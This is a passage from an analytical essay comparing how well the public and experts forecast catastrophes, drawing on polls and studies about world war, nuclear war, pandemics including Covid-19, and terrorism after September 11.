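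The same study offers some evidence that people meant what they said. In telephone surveys in 1990, those who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money, even after the analysis allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. They may have doubted they would live to spend it, though such surveys can't prove that fear was the cause.

By contrast, Fiske's review reports that most Americans in the early 1980s seldom worried about a nuclear war and did nothing about it politically, even though people in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at one third on average and people in Chicago put it at one half. This is compatible with the finding about saving, because anybody can decide to save less, but Fiske found no sign that people thought political action would help.

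Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* (2010) reports that 58% of Americans, and 68% of adults under 30, thought a world war would definitely or probably happen by 2050. That forecast can't be scored until 2050 unless a world war happens sooner.

The YouGov poll in which 45% of Americans called a world war likely within five to ten years took place in April 2025, according to Global News' *World War III imminent, many Americans and Europeans fear* (2025). In Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, the share ranged from 41% to 55%. Between 25% and 44% of respondents in each country said such a war would kill most of the people in the world, a death toll well above the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe.

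Politis' *Politico Poll* (2026) found that 46% of Americans in February 2026 thought a world war likely by 2031, up from 38% the year before. In Britain, the figure rose from 30% to 43%. Emerson College Polling's *Democrats Maintain Midterm Advantage* (2026) found that 63% of likely voters in March, during the American war with Iran, expected a world war within four years, up from 55%.

The difference between Politico's 46% and Emerson's 63% may be mostly due to the polls' answer formats. All of Emerson's reported answers were either likely or unlikely, with 37% calling a world war unlikely. TASS's *US, UK, French citizens see World War III coming* (2026) reports that only 25% of Americans in the Politico poll disagreed that one was likely, so 29% took neither side. Of those who took a side, 65% expected war, almost the same as in Emerson's poll. The war with Iran and Emerson's restriction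 to likely voters could also have affected the result. The share expecting war rose by eight points in a year in both polls, and by Mueller's reasoning that shared rise deserves more weight than either percentage.

Polls on nuclear war have moved even more. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites polls in which the share of Americans who thought a nuclear war likely within ten years rose from 34% just after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 to 67% two years later. By late 2025 it was 46% in YouGov's survey. The war in Ukraine continued throughout, and no obvious discovery about nuclear danger would justify both the doubling and the fall. The polling companies may also have offered different answer choices.

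Part of the 46% may reflect opinions of the president. Among Democrats, 57% thought nuclear war likely, twenty points more than among Republicans. In the same survey, 88% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans lacked confidence in Donald Trump's decisions about nuclear weapons. A president's judgment affects the risk, but the two parties can't both be right about Trump's judgment. In 1986, Fiske found that beliefs about nuclear war varied surprisingly little with political ideology.

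### What the pessimists got right

In the spring of 1945, the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans whether they expected the country "to get in another war within the next 25 years". TIME reported that 36% said yes, another 23% expected one within fifty years, and only 20% thought the Second World War had been the last. Taken literally, only the 36% were right, because the United States went to war in Korea within five years and later in Vietnam.

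Mueller assumed, plausibly, that people at that time understood "another war" to mean another world war, since they had no recent example of a large but limited war. But anyone who only vaguely sensed that the peace would not last made a better forecast than the absence of a world war suggests. The same may be true of people who told pollsters in early 2025 that a world war was coming. By August 2026 the United States had been fighting Iran for five months. *As Iran war drags on, Americans are bracing for more chaos* (Lange and Lewis, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which half the respondents thought American military action there would be destabilizing.

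Near misses also matter in judging public fears. If a world war was a real possibility in 1950 or 1962, people who feared one weren't foolish just because it didn't happen. If the chance of a world war in an average Cold War decade was one in three, and the polls' 62% is treated as a probability, then the public's estimate was 29 points too high, while a calm estimate of 5% would have been 28 points too low. The public therefore did better than the calm forecaster only if the true chance was above about a third. Few experts have put the risk that high, though how much the quiet decades since then should affect estimates of it is a separate problem.

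Assessments of experts' accuracy are also sensitive to near misses. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and well-informed generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but no better at predicting border changes. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, the specialists' advantage disappeared. The samples were small, and the generalists were not a cross-section of the public, but few other studies have scored expert forecasts over 25 years.

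### Scholars and the public before the invasions of Ukraine

Wars that did happen are a different test, because the pessimists were right about them. In late February 2014, researchers at the College of William & Mary asked 905 scholars of international relations whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine. Only 14% said yes. The poll closed on 27 February, and the next day Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol. Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?* found that specialists on Russia or on security did somewhat better than other scholars, while those at the 25 top-ranked institutions did worst.

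The article also warns against judging anyone by a single event. Conspiracy theorists who expect military intervention in every crisis would have looked like good forecasters in 2014. To tell skill from habitual alarm, a pollster also has to ask about wars that don't happen.

The same project polled scholars from 16 December 2021 to 31 January 2022, asking some about Ukraine and others about Taiwan. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, found that 56% of those asked about Ukraine expected Russia to use new military force there within a year, while 20% did not and 24% didn't know. Of those asked about Taiwan, only 11% expected China to use force against it. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022 and China did not attack, so the scholars as a group distinguished the two cases well. They weren't very sure, though, and those who answered the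 question about Ukraine rated their confidence at an average of 6.3 out of 10.

YouGov asked 1,000 American adults between 24 and 26 January whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and 51% said yes, 9% said no and 40% were not sure (*Daily Survey*, 2022). In a larger YouGov poll that week, 47% expected an invasion (The Washington Times, 2022). The public also distinguished between possible targets. In the smaller survey, 62% thought an invasion of Ukraine likely within two years, compared with 25% for Latvia and 21% for Poland, neither of which Russia invaded.

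Among those who said yes or no, 85% of the public and 74% of the scholars expected Russia to attack. This gap does not show that the public forecast the war better. Many scholars may have answered in December, whereas the public answered in a week full of reports about American troops on high alert. Only the scholars' question had a time limit, which was one year. The two questions were also about different events. As Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* pointed out, the scholars' question could have covered a limited operation, and nobody asked them about a full-scale invasion.

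Some specialists made more precise forecasts than the poll allowed. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute argued that a ground invasion was likely, and Russia Matters' *Parsing the Evidence* listed him among the analysts who expected a large-scale attack. But no poll seems to have asked scholars, tested forecasters and the public the same question about Ukraine at the time. The two surveys show that Americans did almost as well as the scholars on this heavily covered crisis. They were less sure what would follow. When asked what the situation would be in a year, 24% expected Ukraine to be independent, 25% expected it to be under Russian control and the rest didn't know.

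### Expert forecasts of nuclear war

There is a closer match on nuclear war. In 2024, Williams and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked all three groups how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

| Group | Respondents | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on nuclear policy | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
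| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| The public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The public's median of 10% was twice the experts', and the experts' was five times the superforecasters'. Anyone who dismisses the public's figure as alarmist has to explain the larger proportional gap between experts and superforecasters. The public's and experts' answers also overlapped. At least a quarter of the public answered 1% or less, and about a quarter of the experts answered 18.5% or more.

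This public sample isn't representative. The institute originally recruited the participants through Facebook advertisements aimed at users interested in world news and similar topics, so they may have been better informed than most people. Their median estimate was 10%, whereas 67% of Americans had called nuclear war likely in the February 2024 poll. The institute's question specified a high death toll and covered about twice as long a period, but much of the gap probably comes from asking people for a number and then taking the median.

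Experts haven't always been much calmer than other people. Williams and colleagues list a 1997 survey in which the median nuclear expert gave a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, and the median non-expert gave 30%. The survey included only 11 experts and 23 non-experts, so it is weak evidence that the two groups agreed, but it doesn't show that expertise made people less worried. In 2005, 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. None occurred, but this counts only slightly against their forecast, which implied an 80% chance of no attack.

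The closest expert forecasts to one of world war come from the 2024 study, which asked about conflicts before 2030. The median expert gave a 5% chance of fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year, 10% for Russia and another NATO country, and 10% for China and the United States. The superforecasters' medians were 1.8%, 5.5% and 6%. Adding these up puts the chance of any such conflict at roughly 25% at most for the experts and 13% for the superforecasters, and a world war would kill far more than 500 people.

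The Politico poll's 46% is the share of Americans who called a world war "likely" by 2031, not a probability, but those people presumably meant a chance well above 25%. The experts' and superforecasters' answers about these conflicts can be scored in January 2030, shortly before the deadlines in the Emerson and Politico polls.

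## Lay and expert forecasts of pandemics

Pandemics have tested forecasters more often than world wars have. *Factors Associated with Increased Risk Perception of Pandemic Influenza in Australia* reports that influenza pandemics have occurred about every thirty years since the mid-eighteenth century. That frequency implies a base rate of roughly 3% a year, or 29% a decade. The evidence on forecasts of whether a pandemic will occur comes from a few polls and one small survey of experts. Researchers have also compared forecasts of how bad a pandemic will get once it has begun, by asking experts and the public the same numerical questions about Covid-19.

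### The bird flu scare

Between December 2003 and February 2006, a bird flu virus called H5N1 infected at least 169 people, most of them in Asia, and killed 91. Scientists feared that it would mutate and start spreading easily from person to person. In November 2005, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) asked 36 people at an American conference on pandemic flu how likely this was within three years. The question defined an efficient spreader as a virus that could pass through at least two generations of human cases (quoted in full in Fischhoff 2006, *Risk Communication for an Avian Flu Emergency*). The median estimate was 15% among the 19 medical experts and 60% among the 17 experts from other fields.

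The virus did not begin to spread efficiently among people in those three years. The medical experts' median implied an 85% chance of that outcome and the non-medical experts' median a 40% chance, so the result favours the medical experts by only about two to one. In October 2006, with two of the three years remaining, Fischhoff told a government meeting that the non-medical experts had exaggerated the risk. He was comparing their forecasts with those of the medical experts, since the outcome was not yet known.

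The base rate also supports the lower figure. If an influenza pandemic occurs every thirty years, the chance of one in any three-year period is about 10%. The medical experts' estimate, made during a scare, was slightly higher, and the others' estimate was six times the base rate.

Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006) reports that if the virus started spreading efficiently, the medical experts' median best case was 20 million deaths worldwide and their median worst case was 180 million. Even the worst case was under 3% of the world's population at the time, well below the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe.

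Someone who wanted to defer to experts in 2005 would have had trouble finding out how likely they thought a flu pandemic was. Perspectives in Health's *Bird Flu* (2005) reported that experts considered a deadly one "quite likely", which could mean a wide range of probabilities. In *2005 Guestbook* (2005), Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, estimated from history alone that there was about a 1 in 500 chance each year of a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918, the worst in some five centuries of records. But some virologists thought the H5N1 bird flu virus had raised the odds above 1 in 30 a year, while others thought it would probably never spread efficiently among people. Over a decade, 1 in 500 a year amounts to a 2% chance and 1 in 30 to a 29% chance.

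Nobody seems to have asked the public the question that Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked the experts. The nearest match is *Avian Flu Survey* (Blendon, Benson and colleagues, 2006), a telephone poll of 1,043 Americans conducted two months later. In it, 62% were concerned about a bird flu pandemic, but only 34% thought there would be any human cases in the United States within a year, and 14% expected the virus to spread widely among people there. There were no human cases in the country that year, so most respondents were right, though they would have seemed wrong to anyone who read the 62% as a forecast.

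The public's 14% is a share of respondents, so its closeness to the medical experts' 15% is a coincidence. Still, at least half of the non-medical experts who gave a number put the chance at 60% or more, so people interested in the subject but without medical training may have been more alarmed than the general public.

Americans were more pessimistic about birds. In Ipsos' *The Associated Press Bird Flu Study* (2006), 61% thought bird flu was likely to reach birds in the United States within a year. The deadly Asian strain did not arrive in that time.

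### Expecting the next pandemic

Before 2009, most experts considered another flu pandemic almost inevitable and thought H5N1 was the most likely cause. In a 2007 survey in New South Wales, Australia, 14.9% of people thought pandemic flu very or extremely likely. A flu pandemic began in June 2009, caused by H1N1 swine flu rather than H5N1.

The experts' apparent success is weak evidence that they forecast better than the public, because they called a pandemic almost inevitable without giving a date. At the base rate, the chance of at least one flu pandemic in a century is about 97%. The Australian figure also excludes people who thought a pandemic was only fairly likely.

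The arrival of swine flu slowly raised the public's estimates of their own risk. *People at Risk of Influenza Pandemics* tracked how people rated their own chance of catching flu, from 1 ("not likely") to 5 ("very likely"). The average rating was 1.82 in March 2008, 2.34 in August 2009 and 2.74 that November, still below the midpoint five months into the pandemic.

The public's best forecast of the onset of a pandemic dates from June 2015, when an Ebola epidemic in West Africa was ending. The World Bank's *Poll* (2015) surveyed 4,000 people in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. According to a news digest from the health policy organization KFF, 40% expected another epidemic like Ebola within ten years and 19% did not. Covid-19 arrived less than five years later. But the respondents had just lived through a year of news about Ebola, and many outbreaks smaller than Covid-19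 could have counted as another such epidemic. The base rate for influenza already implied a 29% chance of a flu pandemic alone over the same period.

Pollsters rarely asked the public how likely a pandemic was before 2020, so there are few lay forecasts to check. Ipsos has asked more often since. *Global Advisor 2021 Predictions* (Ipsos, 2020) found that 47% of adults across 31 countries and territories thought a new virus was likely to cause a new global pandemic in 2021, while 32% thought it unlikely. *Predictions 2025 Report* (Ipsos, 2024) found that 47% expected one in 2025, compared with 48% for 2024. No such pandemic occurred in 2021, 2024 or 2025.

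Three years without a new pandemic are weak evidence against an annual chance of 47%, because at that rate such a run would still happen about 15% of the time. The longer record is much stronger evidence against it. Counting the flu pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 along with Covid-19, there have been four in about 75 years, or roughly 5% a year.

The Ipsos answers also vary in ways that have little to do with the danger. The World Economic Forum's *What does 2021 hold?* (2021) reports that 70% of Malaysians thought a new pandemic likely in 2021, but only about a third of Americans, Britons and Australians did, although all were asked about the same global event. In the same poll, 16% thought human extinction likely in 2021 and 12% expected aliens to visit Earth, so some respondents will apparently call almost anything likely. The war polls rose and fell with the news, but the share expecting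 a pandemic was practically the same in late 2020, when Covid-19 was killing thousands of people a day, as in late 2024.

### The size of Covid-19

There is far better evidence on how well people judged a pandemic that had already begun. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other people in Britain to predict four numbers for the end of 2020. They collected the answers between 7 and 12 April 2020, except for a handful of experts who answered later. For each number, people gave a best estimate and then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

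The researchers counted epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, virologists and clinicians as experts because journalists often asked such people for predictions. They found the experts through social media, and the group included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. Some laypeople struggled with the instructions, so the researchers also looked separately at the 524 who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

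The table gives each group's median estimate, followed by the share of the group whose range contained the outcome.

| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
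| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

The death toll is an official count of people who died within 28 days of a positive test. The other three outcomes are estimates that depend on fatality rates from Imperial College London, so they are less certain.

Both groups expected far too few deaths. The public's median forecast was about a quarter of the actual number, and the experts' was 40% of it. Two large errors in the public's forecasts partly cancelled out, which is why the public doesn't look much worse than the experts. Laypeople typically expected one twenty-fifth of the actual number of infections and more than three times the actual British death rate among the infected. The most numerate laypeople made both errors too, but to a lesser degree.

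Here the public greatly underestimated the scale of a disaster, though it is often accused of exaggerating them. Other surveys suggest the same tendency. In *Influenza pandemic* (Kristiansen, Halvorsen and Gyrd-Hansen, 2007), 48% of 1,168 Norwegians asked about a hypothetical flu pandemic expected fewer deaths than the health authorities did. Recchia and colleagues cite a German survey from mid-March 2020 whose median forecast of Covid-19 deaths by the end of the year was exceeded after just 16 days. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that people in Britain that month underestimated how large the pandemic would be and how long it would last, though health workers did so somewhat less than others.

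Moving the experts' median forecasts of April 2020 a quarter of the way towards the public's would have made four forecasts less accurate. The forecast of British deaths would have fallen from 30,000 to 27,500 and the forecast of infections from 4 million to about 3.1 million. The estimate of deaths per 1,000 infected would have risen from 9.5 to about 17 for Britain and from 10 to 20 for the world. Giving the public some weight would have improved only the British estimate of deaths per 1,000 infected, and only if the weight was below about 15%.

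The experts were still overconfident. If their 75% ranges had been well calibrated, an average of three out of four would have contained the outcome. The actual average was 1.8 for experts, 0.7 for the most numerate laypeople and 0.5 for laypeople as a whole. Part of this overconfidence may come from the order of the questions, since people who have just given a best estimate tend to keep their range close to it.

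Unlike many older comparisons, this one tried to separate the effect of expertise from those of age and sex. Three-quarters of the experts were men, compared with about half of the laypeople, but the experts were still more accurate on all four questions after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The researchers could not fully adjust for numeracy because they hadn't tested it in the experts. All four questions concerned a single epidemic, so a milder winter might have made everyone's forecast of deaths look better.

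Experts can also predict too many deaths, as they often did for the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts of that outbreak, in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of seven "best case" scenarios still predicted more deaths than occurred. Experts were overconfident in both epidemics.

Infectious disease modellers also had mixed results. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 surveys of American modellers between February and May 2020. In mid-March, their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the United States would report between 10,500 and 81,500 cases by 29 March. It reported 139,061. But their 80% range for American deaths by the end of the year, from 195,000 to 1.2 million, included the actual figure of 379,705. They may have done worse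 over two weeks than over nine months because reported cases depended on how fast testing expanded as well as on the virus. Their range for deaths was also very wide, which was sensible in April 2020, though few of the British experts gave such wide ranges.

### The pandemic's effects on society

Experts had no such advantage in forecasting how Covid-19 would change society. For *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) asked 717 behavioural scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, in April and May 2020 whether topics such as depression, loneliness and violent crime would rise or fall in the United States. They put the same questions to 394 ordinary Americans in May. Across ten topics over six months, the scientists got the direction right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance,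 and the public did about equally well. The results were about 95 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did.

After six months, 89% of the scientists had correctly predicted a rise in depression, but only 13% had predicted the right direction of change for life satisfaction and 17% for loneliness. Both scientists and laypeople tended to expect worse outcomes than occurred. So in the same spring, laypeople underestimated how many people would die and were too pessimistic about how the survivors would cope, which makes it hard to correct public expectations with a single rule.

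The tournaments that UCLA Anderson Review described asked harder questions and produced similar results. In the first, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams of scientists received more than three years of monthly data on measures such as political polarization and racial bias, then forecast those measures for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than 802 members of the public who had seen the same data, though they did better on 4 of the 12 measures, including life satisfaction. On 11 of the 12, at least one simple statistical rule, such as extending a past trend, did about as well as the scientists or better.

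Knowing a subject well evidently isn't enough to forecast it accurately. This weakens one explanation for the contrast with Recchia's study, that psychologists have the wrong expertise for forecasting social change. Hutcherson and colleagues found that scientists who claimed expertise in a topic forecast it no better than those who did not. In the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, teams that had published on a topic did better, but having published accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

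Experts' advantage over laypeople seems to depend on whether their field has measured what they are forecasting and knows how it behaves. By April 2020 epidemiologists had early estimates of how many infected people would die, and they knew that official case counts missed most infections. Many laypeople probably knew neither. Psychologists had theories about how isolation affects individuals, but no tested model of how a whole society changes during a pandemic. They often didn't even know what had already changed. When Hutcherson and colleagues asked another group of scientists in the autumn of 2020 how things had changed over the previous six months, the scientists were right 52% of the time.

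The tournament teams' methods fit this explanation. In the first tournament, teams were more accurate than the public only if they based their forecasts on past data rather than on theory or intuition alone. Experts' forecasts of the number of Covid-19 deaths fell in between. Epidemiologists understood how the virus spread, but the toll also depended on what governments and frightened people would do, and experts had the smallest lead over the public on that question.

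## Lay and expert expectations of terrorism

In the spring of 2020, people in Britain expected far fewer Covid-19 deaths than occurred. Americans, by contrast, overestimated how much terrorism would follow the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people. Many security specialists also expected more attacks than occurred, but their errors are harder to measure and were probably much smaller.

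### Americans' estimates of their own risk

The best evidence on public expectations comes from a nationally representative survey of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 in November 2001, which Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. On average, respondents put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack in the next 12 months at about 20%. They put the risk to "the average American" at 48%, as Vedantam (2003) reported in *More Afraid Than We Should Be*. These averages can't both be right, because in a representative sample the average of everyone's own risk is the average American's risk.

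A 20% risk would have meant about 57 million Americans hurt within a year. The September 11 attacks killed or injured roughly 9,000 people, so reaching that total would have taken more than 6,000 attacks on the same scale, or about 17 a day. Lerner told The Washington Post that it would take a September 11 "every day and then some". If anything, this was an understatement, since one such attack a day would hurt only about 1% of the population in a year.

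No major attack occurred in the United States in the 12 months after the survey. John Mueller and Mark Stewart estimate in a Cato Institute paper that terrorists in the United States have killed about one in 50 million Americans per year since 2001. If attacks hurt ten people for each one they killed, the annual chance of being hurt was about 1 in 5 million, and the average survey answer was about a million times too high.

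Some respondents probably weren't giving real estimates. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez et al., 2003) reports that 44% of those living within 100 miles of the site and 20% of those elsewhere answered exactly 50%, which can mean "I don't know". Without these answers, the average outside the New York area falls from 19.7% to about 12%. The median there was 10%, still some 3,000 times too high even for a year as bad as 2001. For an experiment on emotion, the researchers had also just asked everyone to write about what made them angry, afraid or sad about the attacks, and a calmer sample might have given lower numbers.

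The answers contained a little information about actual risk. People near New York put their own risk at 31% on average, higher than people elsewhere did, which had some basis because terrorists had attacked the World Trade Center twice. Where people lived rightly made no difference to their estimates for the average American. But men's estimates of terror risks depended on how close they lived to New York while women's did not, although the danger was presumably much the same for both.

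About two-thirds of the sample answered again at the end of 2002. Their estimates had fallen a lot, but they remembered their earlier estimates as lower than they had been. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) found in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* that the changes were consistent with what people reported about their own experiences that year. So people learned from a quiet year but remembered their error as smaller than it was, which gave them less reason to distrust their next alarming estimate. Fischhoff advised people to judge past decisions from historical records rather than memory, according to Medical News Today (2005).

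### Expecting another attack

Gallup regularly asked Americans how likely "further acts of terrorism" were in the United States "over the next several weeks". Gallup's *Terrorism* lists the results from 2001 to 2017. Ten days after the September 11 attacks, 66% thought further terrorism was likely. The share reached 85% in late October, during anthrax attacks that eventually killed five people, according to USA Today. In July 2003 it was 40%, and for the first time more people thought further terrorism unlikely than likely, according to Carlson's *Public Concern About Terrorism at Post-9/11 Low*. The share was 35% in June 2005 and 55% just after the London bombings the following month. It was 38% in August 2011 and 67% in December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino.

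It is hard to say how often these majorities were right. Those who expected more terrorism in September 2001 were right, since the anthrax attacks followed. In early June 2015, 45% thought further terrorism likely, and within two weeks a white supremacist killed nine people in a church in Charleston. Mueller and Stewart call the question unsatisfactory because respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as terrorism. Someone who counted every firebombing could reasonably have said yes in most of these polls.

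Answers to a more specific question are easier to judge. Pollsters also asked how likely it was that an attack "causing large numbers of American lives to be lost" would occur "in the near future". According to Mueller and Stewart, more than 70% called this likely just after September 11, and about as many did in late 2013. The deadliest attack in the United States between September 11 and their paper killed 49 people, at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Most respondents were therefore wrong for twelve years, unless they considered 49 deaths a large number or meant more than a decade by "the near future".

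The public was also partly repeating what officials had said. Gallup thought warnings from Attorney General John Ashcroft and others had probably added to the rise in October 2001. Pew Research Center reported in *Two Years Later, the Fear Lingers* that in February 2003, shortly after the government raised its alert level to Code Orange, 75% of Americans worried that there would soon be another attack. By the summer, this had fallen to 58%.

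Officials were wrong too. Rudolph Giuliani, New York's mayor in 2001, recalled that any security expert would have predicted "dozens and dozens and multiyears of attacks like this". The journalist Jane Mayer wrote that in the months after the September 11 attacks, virtually the entire American intelligence community was certain that a second, more devastating wave was imminent. These are recollections without recorded probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts.

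### The Lugar survey

A few years later, Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked specialists to estimate the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world. He sent questions to 132 of them in late 2004 and early 2005, received 85 replies, and published the estimates in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005).

| Kind of attack | Median, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Mean, 10 years |
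|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological terrorism with numerous deaths | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical terrorism with numerous deaths | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. None of the four clearly happened by 2015. The closest case was in Iraq in 2007, when insurgents blew up trucks carrying chlorine, but the explosions, not the chlorine, caused most of the deaths.

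One can check several forecasts together by adding up their probabilities and comparing the sum with the number of events that happened. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 10% chance expects one of them to happen on average, even if some events make others more likely. The ten-year medians in Lugar's survey add up to 0.95 and the means to 1.32, so the experts expected about one of the four kinds of attack to occur, but none did.

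A decade without an attack is only weak evidence that the experts exaggerated. Lugar thought their answers implied a combined risk of as much as 70% over ten years, which leaves at least a 30% chance of no attack. A sceptic who had put the combined risk at 10% would have given that outcome a 90% chance, so the quiet decade favours the sceptic's estimate over theirs by at most three to one. A forecast of 10% or 25% can be good even if nothing happens, although Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear weapons, suggested after four quiet years that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid. Only the experts who called an attack within ten years certain were definitely wrong. Four had said this of a nuclear attack and three of a chemical one.

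Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the outcome is stronger evidence against the experts. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. By 2025, North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, was the only country to have acquired them. Of the 63 experts who gave a twenty-year forecast, 60 expected at least two new nuclear states and so overestimated. The question wasn't about terrorism, but the answers suggest that this group tended to be pessimistic about nuclear weapons.

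Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued and said the survey was not a scientific poll. Many of them had spent their careers trying to stop the spread of such weapons, and people who think the danger is slight may be less likely to choose that work. Some experts were far more pessimistic than the group. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he said it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) calculated that a 20% annual risk implies a nearly 90% chance over ten years, and estimated the true figure at about a tenth of Garwin's. If the risk had stayed at 20% a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without an explosion would have been under 2%.

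### Forecasts of biological attacks

In *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014) asked experts for more detailed forecasts. At a workshop, the experts chose the 21 potential biological attackers that worried them most, ranging from al-Qaeda's central organization to a disgruntled scientist with access to dangerous germs. They then estimated the chance that by 2022 each would have the motive, the skilled people, the raw materials and the laboratories or equipment for an attack. For each requirement, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true probability.

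The researchers took the median answer for each requirement and multiplied the four medians. An attacker with a 50% chance of meeting each requirement would have a 6.25% chance of attacking. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy added up the results for the 21 attackers. The midpoints of the ranges implied 2.75 attacks between 2013 and 2022, while the lower ends implied 1.23 and the upper ends 5.4. Clancy reports that there was "apparently" one attack.

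On these figures, the experts' central forecast was almost three times too high. But if attackers act independently and the expected total is 2.75 attacks, there is still a more than 20% chance of seeing no more than one. With the upper figure of 5.4, the chance is only about 2%. Clancy himself says this "isn't a lot to go on".

The count is also uncertain. START, the research centre at the University of Maryland that ran the project, described its subject as attacks on American targets. In 2013, two Americans separately mailed letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama, and a Canadian woman sent one to President Trump in 2020. If these count as biological attacks, there were at least three, and the midpoint forecast was about right.

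Multiplying the answers may itself have distorted the result. An organization that has recruited skilled biologists is also more likely to obtain germs and a laboratory, so treating the requirements as independent understates the chance of meeting all of them. On the other hand, the formula overstates the chance of an attack by leaving out the possibility that police arrest a group that has met all four requirements.

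### Polls on nuclear terrorism

In a 2010 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of Americans said terrorists would definitely or probably attack the United States with a nuclear weapon by 2050. People with no more than a high school education were more likely to say so than people with more education. In a YouGov survey in late 2025, 44% thought it likely that terrorists or criminals would use a nuclear weapon in the country within ten years. Neither expectation can be scored until such an attack happens or the period it covers ends.

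Lugar's experts gave a median estimate of 20% for a nuclear attack by anyone, anywhere in the world, within ten years, and 79% of them thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry one out. The public's 44% is a share of respondents, so it is fairer to compare it with the share of experts who saw at least a 50% chance of an attack. For a nuclear attack within five years, 9 of 82 experts (11%) did. The share would have been higher for ten years, but probably not as high as 44%.

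The experts look worse in the same comparison for dirty bombs. Of the 82 who answered, 40 put the chance of a dirty bomb attack within ten years at 50% or more. A pollster could have reported that 49% of experts expected a dirty bomb to hit a major part of a city by 2015. That headline would have resembled the ones about the public, and those experts would have been wrong.

### Whether warnings prevented attacks

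The pessimists' best defence is that people listened to them. Mueller and Stewart estimate that the United States increased domestic security spending by a total of well over $1 trillion after 2001, and it spent trillions more on pursuing terrorists abroad. Experts pressed for more. In Lugar's survey, 79% said their own country spent too little on non-proliferation. In a Council on Foreign Relations report, Ferguson (2006) complained that the government had not yet made preventing nuclear terrorism its highest priority. If such warnings led governments to prevent attacks, the lack of catastrophic attacks is partly the experts' achievement and doesn't show that they exaggerated.

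A decade without nuclear terrorism is weak evidence about whether the warnings helped reduce a serious danger or wasted money. Suppose the chance of an attack during the decade would have been 30% without new defences, and the defences cut it to 10%. The chance of no attack was then 90%. If the risk had been only 2% all along, the chance of no attack would have been 98%, so the outcome is almost equally likely in both cases.

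The argument that prevention stopped the expected attacks works better for warnings than for forecasts. Lugar asked for the chance that an attack would occur, so a good answer would have allowed for whatever governments were likely to do to prevent it. Prevention also cannot explain the public's high estimates in November 2001. If the average estimate, a 20% chance of being injured within a year, had been right in the absence of preventive measures, those measures would have had to save about 57 million Americans from injury in that year.

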